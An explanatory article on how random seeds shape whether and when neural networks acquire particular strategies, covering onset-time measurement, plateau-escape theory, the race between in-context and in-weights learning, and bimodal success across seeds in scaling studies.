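# How the random seed affects when and whether neural networks learn particular strategies

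## Training recipes, random seeds and the onset of a strategy

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, software sets the weights at random and then changes them slightly, thousands or millions of times, so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. The software usually shuffles the examples too. A developer who trains the same network twice, with the same data and code, can therefore get two networks that solve the task in different ways, or one that solves it and one that never does. Researchers who look at random seeds study how much of a trained network depends on the developer's choices and how much on this randomness.

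In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to answer "true" for properly nested strings of parentheses, such as "(())", and "false" for strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could fit this data perfectly either by comparing the two totals or by checking that the parentheses pair off in the proper order. The two rules disagree only on strings such as "))((", which have equal totals but are not properly nested, and the training data contained no such strings. After training, two networks with the same settings and the same data could differ by more than 90 percentage points in how often they rejected these strings, even though both scored at least 99% on new strings of the kinds used in training.

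The *training recipe* is everything the developer chooses before training: the data, the architecture (the network's layout), the objective (the quantity that training pushes up or down), the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), the hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the size of each weight change) and the length of training. The *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices the recipe leaves open. Software feeds it to a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a long sequence of numbers that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. A *run* is the training of one network with one recipe and one seed.

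Seeds are only labels, so seed 43 is no more like seed 42 than seed 9,001 is. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the initial weights one seed produces at two model sizes have no meaningful relation to each other, although holding the seed fixed is standard practice when comparing sizes.

A *strategy* is a way of solving the training task that an identifiable mechanism inside the network carries out. Counting and nesting are both strategies, though identifying the mechanism behind a strategy can be difficult. Li and colleagues studied attention heads in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. At each position in the input, an attention head computes how much weight to give to other positions and brings in a mixture of information from them. A transformer layer holds several heads, each with its own learned weights.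 In some of the parentheses networks, certain heads tracked where the nesting failed, and networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Yet the networks followed the nesting rule more when Li and colleagues disabled the most common type of these heads, which shows that a component can be a reliable sign of a strategy without helping to carry it out.

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way in situations that may never have occurred in training. A network's tendency to accept "))((" is one example. The network had this tendency before anyone tested it on that string, and no score on the familiar strings revealed it.

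The same contrast appears in tasks that don't involve parentheses. In-distribution accuracy (accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data) usually varies little between seeds, while behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can vary a great deal. In the classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar test sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that swapped subject and object (if the doctor visited the lawyer, did the lawyer visit the doctor?), they scored anywhere from 0.0% to 66.2%. In a closely related test, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better networks relied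 on syntax and the others on something close to word overlap without regard to order. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that runs differ on unfamiliar data throughout training as well as at the end.

Even the small differences between seeds on familiar data partly reflect the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of seeds whose accuracy differed by more than one percentage point on a standard set of small photographs. It also argues that choosing the higher-scoring seed raises the score on that test set but does not improve accuracy on new photographs from the same source.

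Models trained with different seeds can get similar scores while answering individual questions differently. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two failed runs at the largest size. But on individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between two seeds of the same model settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical answers. The seed's effect on the timing of learning can also depend on the task. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained models with 40 seeds on image classification, and training progressed smoothly and almost identically across seeds. When they trained models with 40 seeds on modular addition (add two numbers, keep the remainder after division by 113), the models reached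 high accuracy on held-out sums at times that differed by thousands of epochs (passes through the training data).

### What the seed controls, and what it does not

The most familiar random choice is the initial weights, followed by the order of the data. The software that van der Wal and colleagues used shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed changes which texts share a sequence as well as their order. A third random choice is the split between training and test data, which determines the examples the network trains on. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, lists this split among the random factors of a deep-learning experiment.

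Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness. A reinforcement-learning agent is a system, often a neural network, that chooses actions in an environment such as a game and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. When the software generates game levels at random, the seed can determine which levels the agent meets, and often the agent's random moves as well. The sources of randomness also interact here, because different initial weights produce different actions, which lead to different experience.

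The seed does not control rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 plus 1 is rounded to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split a sum among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different types of processor divide the work differently, and that the settings that force repeatable results on one type do not make results match across types. Networks trained with these rounding differences can have similar accuracy but very different individual predictions.

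Rounding errors of this size matter because each training step builds on the last. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final network. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) found that changing only the number of processor threads altered which seeds of a tiny network learned modular arithmetic. A recipe and a seed therefore determine a run only if the machine and software are also fixed.

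One seed often sets several of these choices at once. In the main PolyPythias runs, the same seed determines both the initial weights and which examples go into each batch (the group of examples used for one weight update), so a difference between two runs cannot be attributed to one or the other. A crossed design uses separate seeds for initial weights and data order, and trains a network for every combination. Researchers can then measure the effect of either one by comparing runs that differ only in that seed.

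The grid also shows whether the two sources act separately. Write the accuracy in row *i* and column *j* as

accuracy = average + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + *c*(*i*, *j*),

where *a* belongs to the initial weights, *b* to the data order and *c* to the particular combination, and let A, B and C be the variances of these terms. The total variance is A + B + C. Fixing the initial weights leaves B + C, and fixing the data order leaves A + C. If C were zero and the two sources equally strong, fixing either would halve the variance and bring the standard deviation down to about 71% of its full value. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) filled in such a grid for BERT, with the initial weights of its final layer as one factor, and found something else: fixing either source left a standard deviation only slightly below the full one. By the formula, C must then be large. Some of it may be noise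 that neither seed controls, since each cell held a single run, but the result suggests that a good set of initial weights is largely good for a particular order of data.

Li and colleagues combined each of five sets of initial weights with each of three data orders, and did so for 18 recipes that varied the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay. Weight decay discourages solutions that need large weights by shrinking every weight a little at each step. Initial weights and data order were about equally influential, and either one alone could produce the 90-point differences. But the recipe limited which strategies a network could learn. No one-layer network learned nesting, whatever its seed. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned to count. Without it, 12 of 30 learned to count and the other 18 judged unfamiliar strings by their first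 symbol, so the seed affected one-layer networks too. Only the deeper networks could learn either counting or nesting, depending on the seed.

Other experiments isolate individual sources of randomness. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) includes runs that further trained two pretrained image networks, each from the same starting weights every time, so that only the data order varied randomly. In the two best configurations, one or two of five seeds still did much worse on every unfamiliar test set. For one model size, van der Wal and colleagues released extra runs that change only the data order or only the starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to track which domains of text contributed most at each stage of training. The broad pattern was the same in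 all of them, though data order may have had a slightly stronger influence.

### Measuring when a strategy appears

The *onset time* of a strategy is the first training step at which a stated measure of it passes a stated threshold. With *m*(*t*) for the measure at step *t* and θ for the threshold,

T = the smallest *t* for which *m*(*t*) ≥ θ.

This definition does not specify *m* or θ, and researchers choose them differently even for the same task. On modular arithmetic, *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) uses the first step above 99% test accuracy, which came at a mean of 3,398 steps (standard deviation 361) over nine runs of one recipe. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, use 95%. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) instead measures the delay between reaching 99% accuracy on the training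 examples and 98% on the others. Ootani counts a run as successful if it ever reaches 70%, but also reports results at other cut-offs. With one strength of weight decay, nine runs in ten succeed at 70% and seven in ten at 80%.

Researchers also usually save or test the network at intervals rather than at every step, so the onset they record is the first checkpoint past the threshold. The PolyPythias checkpoints double in spacing up to step 512, then come every 1,000 steps. This spacing is coarse around step 1,000, when the models start to answer better than chance.

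Finally, a run may end before the strategy appears. For such a *censored run*, we know only that the onset time exceeds the training length. Five invented runs of 10,000 steps each illustrate how these choices affect a reported mean.

| Run | First step at 50% accuracy | First step at 95% accuracy | Recorded onset at 95%, checkpoint every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,100 | 2,300 | 3,000 |
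| B | 3,050 | 3,900 | 4,000 |
| C | 4,400 | 5,100 | 6,000 |
| D | 6,200 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| E | 9,400 | none by 10,000 | none by 10,000 |
| Mean of runs with an onset | 5,030 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Mean with 10,000 entered for a censored run | 5,030 | 6,000 | 6,400 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 95% delays every run, but the mean over successful runs falls from 5,030 to 5,000 because run E, the slowest, no longer counts as successful. The wide checkpoint spacing adds 500 steps on average. If training had stopped at step 8,000, run D would have been excluded too, and the mean would have fallen to about 3,770 even though the networks were the same. Entering 10,000 for run E helps, but understates its true onset by an unknown amount. The median is more robust, since at the 95% threshold it is 5,100 however late run E's onset might have been.

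In real data, the mean onset can depend greatly on how runs without an onset are counted. In one configuration, Hampton and colleagues crossed five train/test splits with five model seeds and stopped all 25 runs at 50,000 epochs. Eight had crossed the threshold by then. The mean onset was 37,350 epochs over those eight, and 45,952 over all 25 when the other 17 were counted as 50,000. Where runs stop at different times, statisticians use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to the running times of logic solvers. At each observed onset time, the estimator multiplies the estimated share of runs still without an onset by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of runs with an onset at that time and *n* is the number still under observation without an onset just before it. The quantity worth reporting is therefore the whole *onset distribution*, which is the spread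 of onset times over seeds for one recipe, including the share of runs with no onset.

### Whether, when, for how long, and which

An onset distribution first shows whether a strategy appears within the training length. For some language model skills, for example, results at one model size can be bimodal, with most runs clustered around success or failure and few in between. A censored run, which ends before the strategy appears, doesn't show whether the strategy would have appeared with more training.

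The main issue in both grokking and induction heads is when the strategy appears. In grokking, a network generalizes to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predict the token that followed it.

In-context learning, the ability to solve a task from information in the input without any change to the weights, can appear and then fade with further training, and an early onset does not guarantee that it will last. Hampton and colleagues compared an ordinary two-layer network with a variant that, among other changes, rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length. All 25 runs of each crossed the threshold, the variant after 1,608 epochs on average and the ordinary network after 18,368. At epoch 50,000, however, 23 of the ordinary network's runs were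 above the threshold, compared with 20 of the variant's. Hampton and colleagues planned this comparison after seeing the endpoints, so it is better evidence that a strategy can appear early without lasting than that this variant is less stable.

When several strategies earn the same training score, a situation known as underspecification, the question is which one a network learns. The goals of reinforcement-learning agents are the main example, and the parentheses networks are a smaller one. Onset times measured on the training score do little to distinguish these runs, because every run can reach a high score at the usual time. Telling them apart requires an input on which the strategies produce different behavior, or an examination of the network's internals.

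## How small starting differences change when and whether a strategy appears

Two runs of the same training recipe start from slightly different weights. The difference matters most when training begins with a plateau, a long stretch in which the loss (the error that training reduces) hardly changes before it falls abruptly. During the plateau, the network often already contains a weak version of the component that will solve the task. This component grows slowly because it is small, so a seed that makes it slightly larger at the start can make the loss fall many steps earlier.

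### Escape from a plateau

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. Training stops where the slope is zero for every weight, as it is at a *saddle point*, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A network close to a saddle point usually moves away, slowly at first. In a deep network without nonlinear steps, the point where all weights are zero is a saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) shows that the time needed to escape this saddle grows without limit as the initial weights shrink towards zero.

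Let *x* be the network's displacement from the saddle along a direction in which the loss falls. Near an ordinary saddle, *x* grows in proportion to its own size, like money at compound interest. In symbols, d*x*/d*t* = *rx*, so *x*(*t*) = *x*₀e^(*rt*), and the time to escape is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln(*d*/|*x*₀|).

Here *x*₀ is the initial displacement, which depends on the seed, and the bars mean we use only its size. The growth rate *r* depends mainly on the recipe. The distance *d* is the displacement at which we count the network as having escaped, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sign of *x*₀ determines which side the network leaves on, and therefore which strategy it learns if the two sides lead to different ones.

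Suppose *r* is 0.01 per step and *d* is 1. A run that starts at 0.001 escapes after 691 steps, and one that starts at 0.0001 escapes after 921. Each halving of the starting value adds 69 steps. If *x*₀ is normally distributed across seeds with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001, the median run escapes at step 730. About 8% of runs take more than 921 steps and 0.8% take more than 1,151, because some seeds start very close to zero. Only 0.3% escape before step 581, so the formula predicts a long tail of late runs and almost no very early ones.

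Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found an onset distribution of this shape on a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of *n* random bits, and the label depends on whether an odd or even number of *k* particular bits are ones. The network has to discover which *k* bits count, and no smaller group of bits gives any clue. Over a million runs, the times to solve the task had a heavy late tail, and no run succeeded near the start. A random search would have produced the opposite pattern, because it is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one. When they trained repeatedly from the same initial weights with different random examples, the runs solved the task at similar times, so the initial weights affected the timing on this task much more than the examples did. They also found measures of the network's internals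 that improved steadily while the error stayed flat.

The logarithm in the formula applies only to some networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how the escape time depends on the number of layers that start with small weights. Its simplest example is a chain of single weights whose product is the network's output. Some weights start at the same small value ε, and each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other small ones. With one small weight there are no others, so it grows at a constant rate. With two, each grows at a rate proportional to its size, as in the formula above. With three, the rate is proportional to the square of its size, which is far slower when the weights are tiny. The table gives the time to reach 0.1 when the constant of proportionality is 1.

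| Layers that start small | Escape time from ε = 0.001 | Escape time from ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.0999 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 990 | 9,990 |

With a start ten times smaller, escape takes 1% longer in the first row, 50% longer in the second and ten times as long in the third. Rawal and DeWeese prove that these three patterns also hold in nonlinear networks with smooth activation functions, where adding further layers of ordinary size changes only the constant. In simulations with 12 random initializations per condition, they fitted this constant at one starting size and closely predicted the escape times at other sizes. The predictions also held on handwritten digits and small photographs, with eight initializations each. But ε is a setting in the recipe, so these experiments confirm that the starting size matters but don't show how much ordinary seeds differ. The theory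 also requires the target to be correlated with the individual inputs, so it doesn't cover sparse parity with two or more relevant bits.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, analyze a case in which the seed's contribution is explicit. Two neurons have to learn to reproduce two target neurons. From a small start, both first move towards the average of the two targets and approach a saddle where they are identical. They can separate only because they were slightly different at the start. Under certain conditions on the initial weights, the time to separate is

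(1/μ) ln(*R*^μ/*a*)

up to a bounded error, where *a* is the initial difference between the neurons along the direction that separates the targets, *R* is their average initial size and μ is the growth rate. Halving *a* adds (ln 2)/μ, just as halving *x*₀ did above.

The number of inputs also matters, because a random starting direction overlaps less with any particular direction when there are more inputs. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026), the initial overlaps with the target are about 1/√*N* for *N* inputs and grow at a rate proportional to their size. By the plateau formula, increasing *N* from 100 to 10,000 would add (ln 10)/*r* to the escape time.

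Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the two neurons eventually reach a perfect solution from almost every starting point. The seed affects when the neurons separate and which neuron matches which target, but either arrangement computes the same function. The seed can affect whether a strategy appears at all only if something else intervenes, such as training ending or another strategy removing the error first.

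### Attention strength and the onset of in-context learning

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, study a task with such a competing strategy. Before training, they generate *K* pairs, each consisting of a random vector (the item) and a random label, +1 or −1. Each training example shows the network *N* of these pairs (the context), then repeats one of the *N* items without its label. The network must supply the label, which it can do by looking it up in the context (in-context learning, or ICL) or by recalling it from its weights (*in-weights learning*, or IWL). Nguyen and Reddy measure ICL by testing the network on new pairs that it cannot have memorized, and IWL by testing it on familiar items whose pairs are missing from the context.

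Their transformer has one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of neurons in layers. With *N* = 100, it memorizes when *K* is far below about 10,000 and learns to look labels up when *K* is far above. To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model in which the perceptron does all the memorizing, the attention head does all the looking up, and the prediction depends on the sum of their outputs. Two numbers describe the head. The attention strength β controls how strongly the head favors the pair whose item matches the target, and the readout *w* multiplies the labels that the head brings back. The share of attention on the matching pair is

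e^β/(e^β + *N* − 1).

At β = 0 the head treats all pairs alike, so with *N* = 100 the matching pair gets 1% of the attention. It gets half when β reaches about 4.6. Looking up labels reliably requires both β and *w* to be large, and both start near zero. Early in training they grow according to

d*w*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*)(e^β − *c*₂*w*)

dβ/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*)*w*e^β.

The factor *c*₁ is the average probability that the perceptron assigns to the wrong label. It starts at about 1/2 and falls towards 0 as the perceptron memorizes the pairs. The factor *c*₂ rises from about 1/2 towards 1 and slightly limits *w*. At first, *w* grows slowly because *N* is large.

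The readout starts to grow even when β is zero, because the context as a whole carries a little information. If 53 of the 100 labels are +1, the target's label is +1 with probability 53%, so a small positive *w* reduces the loss. Once *w* is positive, stronger attention to the matching pair also reduces the loss, so β rises. As β rises, both grow faster. The start is therefore a nearly flat slope rather than a true saddle, so the network always learns to look labels up eventually unless the perceptron memorizes everything first.

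The onset time follows in three steps, if *w* starts at 0 and β at a small value β₀. Early on, *c*₂*w* is small compared with e^β, so we can drop it. Dividing the first equation by the second then gives d*w*/dβ = 1/*w*, which means that *w* = √(2(β − β₀)). Substituting this into the second equation leaves an equation in β alone, and integrating it from β₀ to infinity gives the total time. If the perceptron memorizes nothing, so that *c*₁ stays at 1/2, the result is

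*t*_ICL ≈ *N*√(2π) · e^(−β₀).

The units are proportional to training steps, but the theory does not determine the constant. By the same approximation, β takes about 84% of the wait to rise by 1. With *N* = 100 and β₀ = 0, the head still gives the matching pair less than 3% of its attention at that point, which is why accuracy seems to jump at the end.

For *N* = 100, the formula gives about 338 time units for β₀ = −0.3, 251 for β₀ = 0 and 186 for β₀ = +0.3. The three networks would be hard to tell apart at the start, when they give the matching pair 0.74%, 1.00% and 1.35% of their attention, but the slowest takes 1.8 times as long as the fastest. Lowering β₀ from 0 to −0.3 adds 88 units, while raising it from 0 to +0.3 removes only 65.

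This asymmetry produces a long tail. If β₀ is normally distributed over seeds, the onset time has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for β₀, the median onset is 251. The fastest 1% of seeds need less than 125 units, about 126 below the median, while the slowest 1% need more than 504, about 253 above it. When β₀ is strongly negative, the onset time instead grows as *N*e^(−2β₀), which would stretch the tail further.

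### How a late onset becomes no onset

So far the perceptron has memorized nothing. When it does memorize, *c*₁ falls, and both growth equations slow down because there is less error left for the head to correct. The condition for onset at time *t* becomes

*I*(*t*) = *N*√(2π) · e^(−β₀),

where *I*(*t*) is twice the total of *c*₁ accumulated up to time *t*. With no memorization, *I*(*t*) is simply *t*. With memorization, it levels off at a limit, which Nguyen and Reddy interpret as the time the perceptron takes to memorize the data. A seed whose *t*_ICL exceeds this memorization time never acquires ICL, however long training continues.

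The table continues the example with *N* = 100, assuming for simplicity that *c*₁ falls exponentially. The last row uses an assumed mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.3 for β₀ across seeds.

| β₀ | Onset without memorization | Onset with memorization time 300 | Onset with memorization time 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 338 | never | never |
| 0 | 251 | 542 | never |
| +0.3 | 186 | 289 | 528 |
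| Share of seeds that acquire ICL | 100% | 73% | 23% |

The 23% are the seeds with β₀ above 0.23, and the 73% are those with β₀ above −0.18. Memorization also delays the seeds that succeed, and it delays those that barely succeed the most.

The memorization time depends on the training setup. When Nguyen and Reddy trained perceptrons alone on between 500 and 50,000 pairs, it grew roughly as the number of pairs, *K*, to the power 0.7. Raising the memorization time from 200 to 300 would take about 1.8 times as many pairs. In the example, a tenfold increase in *K* would raise the memorization time from 100 to 500 and the share of successful seeds from about 0.1% to 99%. The seed affects the final outcome mainly between those extremes. Memorization hardly varied across the three seeds they tried, so in this theory the differences between runs come from the attention head.

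Nguyen and Reddy's perceptron could memorize 10,000 pairs almost perfectly, so the switch from memorizing to looking up depended on the relative speed of the two processes in their network, and not, as a rival explanation holds, on running out of room to memorize. If the perceptron could never memorize all the pairs, some error would always remain and every seed would acquire ICL eventually, so a failed run would just be one that stopped too early. The same would be true if most of the error came from very rare pairs that the perceptron never learned.

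### Tests with many seeds

Nguyen and Reddy tested the theory on the original transformer. To measure onset without memorization, they drew new pairs at every training iteration and recorded when accuracy on unfamiliar pairs passed 95%. They trained the model with about 100 seeds for each context length (at least 130, according to the appendix). The median onset time grew in proportion to *N*, as the formula predicts, and the distribution had a long tail of late onsets at every *N*. A two-layer transformer, trained with at least 29 seeds per context length, gave broadly similar results.

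They then trained about 250 seeds near the threshold *K*\* ≈ 10⁴, where the theory predicts that some seeds acquire ICL before they memorize the data and others do not. At *K* = 9,666, most runs either acquired ICL fairly early or had not acquired it when training stopped at about 450,000 iterations. Few acquired it late. The runs without ICL might still have acquired it after that point, but if the theory is right, more training would not help a run that has already memorized its data, because almost no error is left to drive the growth of β. The next section covers larger models, which also form two clusters near a threshold.

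The theory also predicts how the threshold *K*\* grows with *N*. If *t*_ICL grows in proportion to *N* and the memorization time grows as *K* to the power 0.7, *K*\* should grow as *N* to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The measured exponent was about 1.41. This is good evidence for a race between the two processes, since the 0.7 came from separate experiments with perceptrons alone. The evidence about individual seeds is weaker, because none of these tests compares each transformer's initial attention strength with its onset time, and other kinds of variation between seeds could also produce a long tail or two clusters.

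In another experiment, Nguyen and Reddy changed only the mix of labels, so that every context contained exactly *N*/2 of each kind. The network could no longer use the majority label as a clue, and nothing pushed *w* upwards at the start. In the simplified model, the term e^β in the first growth equation becomes e^β − 1 and the restraining term disappears, which makes the point *w* = β = 0 a true saddle. Near this point, *w* + β grows exponentially at a rate of *c*₁/*N*, so the plateau formula applies with *x*₀ = *w*₀ + β₀. With *N* = 100 and *c*₁ = 1/2, a starting sum of 0.1 takes about 460 time units to reach 1, and a starting sum of 0.01 takes about 920.

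If the sum starts negative, both numbers become more negative and the head learns to avoid the matching pair. According to the equations, it then averages the other 99 labels and reverses the result. This gives a weak clue, because in a balanced context the other labels lean slightly toward the opposite of the target's label. The seed can therefore prevent lookup even without memorization. Nguyen and Reddy trained the transformer with about 20 seeds for each *K* and counted a run as successful if its final accuracy on new pairs exceeded 75%. Many more runs failed than with the original data, and some settled at an intermediate accuracy. The threshold *K*\* was also much higher. A small change to the data thus made the outcome depend much more on the seed.

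### Width and luck in sparse parity

In the model above, each seed gives a single attention head one starting position. A wide network has many neurons, each with its own starting position, and one good start may be enough for the network to learn the strategy. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied this effect on sparse parity with a limited set of training examples.

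Their theory covers two-layer networks in which each neuron starts connected to only *s* of the *n* input bits, chosen at random. A neuron is lucky if its *s* bits include all *k* bits that determine the label, which happens with probability roughly (*s*/*n*)^*k*. A lucky neuron needs on the order of *s*^(*k*−1) examples to find the right bits, instead of *n*^(*k*−1). With *n* = 50, *k* = 4 and *s* = 10, that is 1,000 examples instead of 125,000, ignoring constant factors.

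In the same example, the exact probability that a given neuron is lucky is about 0.09%. If *p* is this probability, the probability that a network with *M* neurons has at least one lucky neuron is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*.

This comes to 9% for 100 neurons, 60% for 1,000 and more than 99.9% for 10,000. The seed still determines which neurons are lucky, but in the widest network almost every seed produces at least one. A developer can therefore reduce the seed's influence by widening the network.

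Edelman and colleagues also prove a limit on what such training can achieve. For the hardest choice of relevant bits, and with small worst-case errors in each weight update, the probability that training picks up any information about those bits is at most roughly

2 × (parameters × steps × examples)/(number of possible sets of *k* bits).

Doubling the number of parameters, steps or examples doubles this ceiling. A developer who is short of all three can still occasionally succeed by trying many seeds.

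Edelman and colleagues carried out about 200,000 training runs. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the number of examples from 100 to 1,000,000, and plotted the share of 50 runs that succeeded for each combination. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. In some of the narrower networks, the share of successes fell as the number of examples rose. The results were similar when every neuron started connected to all the inputs, as is usual in practice, although the proofs do not cover that case. Greater width also tended to improve accuracy on new examples in 16 real classification tasks with data in tables, but that result is weak evidence of how much the outcome varies between seeds.

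### What the simplified models leave out

The growth equations describe training on the average slope of the loss, in infinitely small steps. Real training estimates the slope from a small batch of examples, and the resulting noise can push a network off a saddle even if *x*₀ is zero. It can also enlarge or cancel a very small *x*₀, so the order of the data can affect the onset too. Rawal and DeWeese report that their predictions still hold with this kind of noise, and in sparse parity the initial weights mattered most. But in the BERT experiments described earlier, fixing the initial weights removed little of the variation between runs, so they don't matter most in every task.

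The lookup model also greatly simplifies the transformer. Nguyen and Reddy replace the weight matrices that determine attention with a single number, β. They assume that the head and the perceptron work independently, that items do not resemble one another and that the context holds only one copy of the target. They call the model phenomenological, meaning that it reproduces the transformer's behavior but does not follow mathematically from its equations. It also reproduces the gradual loss of ICL when training continues for long enough with weight decay on the attention head.

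A network may have more than two strategies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares a transformer's predictions with those of four strategies. The network can memorize the processes that generated its training sequences or generalize to new ones, and in either case it can use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. During training, the loss plateaued near the levels these strategies would achieve, so a network can spend a long time on one before it moves to another. With enough different processes in the training data, the network skipped memorization and switched abruptly to the strategy that generalizes from pairs.

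## Success and failure across seeds at the same model size

In the lookup task, runs of one small transformer near the threshold divided into those that learned to look labels up and those that did not. Larger networks can have bimodal outcomes like this on other skills. The mean score over all runs is then a mixture of successes and failures:

mean = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, *S* is the mean score of the successful runs and *F* is the mean score of the failed ones. A higher mean can come from more successes or from better ones, and the mean alone does not show which.

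In the invented example below, successful runs average 90% at every size and failed runs average 2%.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Mean over all runs | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.8% | about 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 24.0% | about 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 37.2% | about 2% |
| 4 | 55% | 50.4% | about 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 63.6% | about 90% |
| 6 | 85% | 76.8% | about 90% |

The share of successes and the mean rise in equal steps, but the most common outcome jumps from 2% to 90% when the share passes one half. Scaling studies usually plot one run per size, which is like drawing one run at random from each row. In this example, 41% of such plots would show a single clean jump from failure to success, at a size that depends on which runs were drawn. In another 58%, some network would fail even though a smaller one succeeded.

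### Counting and addition

Zhao and colleagues measured such distributions directly by training small transformers from hundreds of seeds at each size. In the addition task, the training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40. The networks wrote each answer in reverse, with hints that marked the position of each digit, and an answer counted only if all of it was correct. The study trained 200 seeds at each size in two series of networks, one with six layers and 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and the other with eight heads per layer and 1 to 12 layers.

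At the smallest sizes, no run could add the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs' scores formed a high cluster and a low one. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it scored above 20%. The exact cut-off matters little when few runs score between the clusters. The share of successful runs and their mean score both rose gradually with size, apart from a sharp change between two and three layers, but the most common score jumped at a single size, as the table shows.

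In the counting task, the network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out the sequence from one to the other. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and a run counted as successful if it scored above 50% on sequences of 60. With 250 seeds per size and the depth fixed at four layers, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, so the dip came entirely from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. For example, if that share fell from 60% to 40% while the mean accuracy of successful runs rose from 80% to 90%, and failed runs scored 0, the overall mean would fall from 48% to 36%. A plot of the overall mean would hide the improvement among the successful runs.

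Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) reported in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that depth affects the chance of success and width affects how well successful runs perform. In the counting task, however, width also affected the chance of success.

A plot of score against model size can look sudden or smooth depending on the seed. Breakthroughness, a common measure of suddenness, divides the total change in score by a typical change between neighbouring sizes, so it is high when most of the change happens in one or two steps. On the counting task, seed 93 produced the most sudden curve and seed 205 came closest to a straight line. These are the extremes among 250 seeds, and networks of different sizes that share a seed have nothing else in common. The two curves show how much chance can alter a plot with one run per size, but they don't show that seed 93 generally tends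 to produce jumps.

### Minimum capacity and typical success

On addition, the successful cluster appeared abruptly, already separate from the failures, at three layers in one series and at two heads per layer in the other. Zhao and colleagues interpret this point as the *minimum capacity*, the smallest size at which a network can learn the skill. The success rate passed half only at larger sizes, so a developer who trains one network per size is likely to overestimate the size that the skill requires. On counting, the limit depended on depth. One-layer networks were almost perfect at the training lengths, but none could count to the greater length, however wide they were.

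The number of seeds limits how precisely anyone can locate a minimum capacity. If all 200 runs at some size fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The boundary on addition is also less clear than it seems, because an appendix lists two-layer networks among the most clearly bimodal.

A run may also fail because of other training settings. The addition runs stopped after 30,000 steps, so the failed runs are censored, and some might have succeeded with more training. Zhao and colleagues also used the same learning rate (the setting that scales each weight change) at every size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small language models are much more sensitive to such settings than larger ones. When they chose settings at random, 7.9% of the choices got a model with 4 million weights close to its best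 possible loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. They measured loss, not the share of successful seeds, but their result suggests that success could rise with size partly because the chosen settings happen to suit larger networks better.

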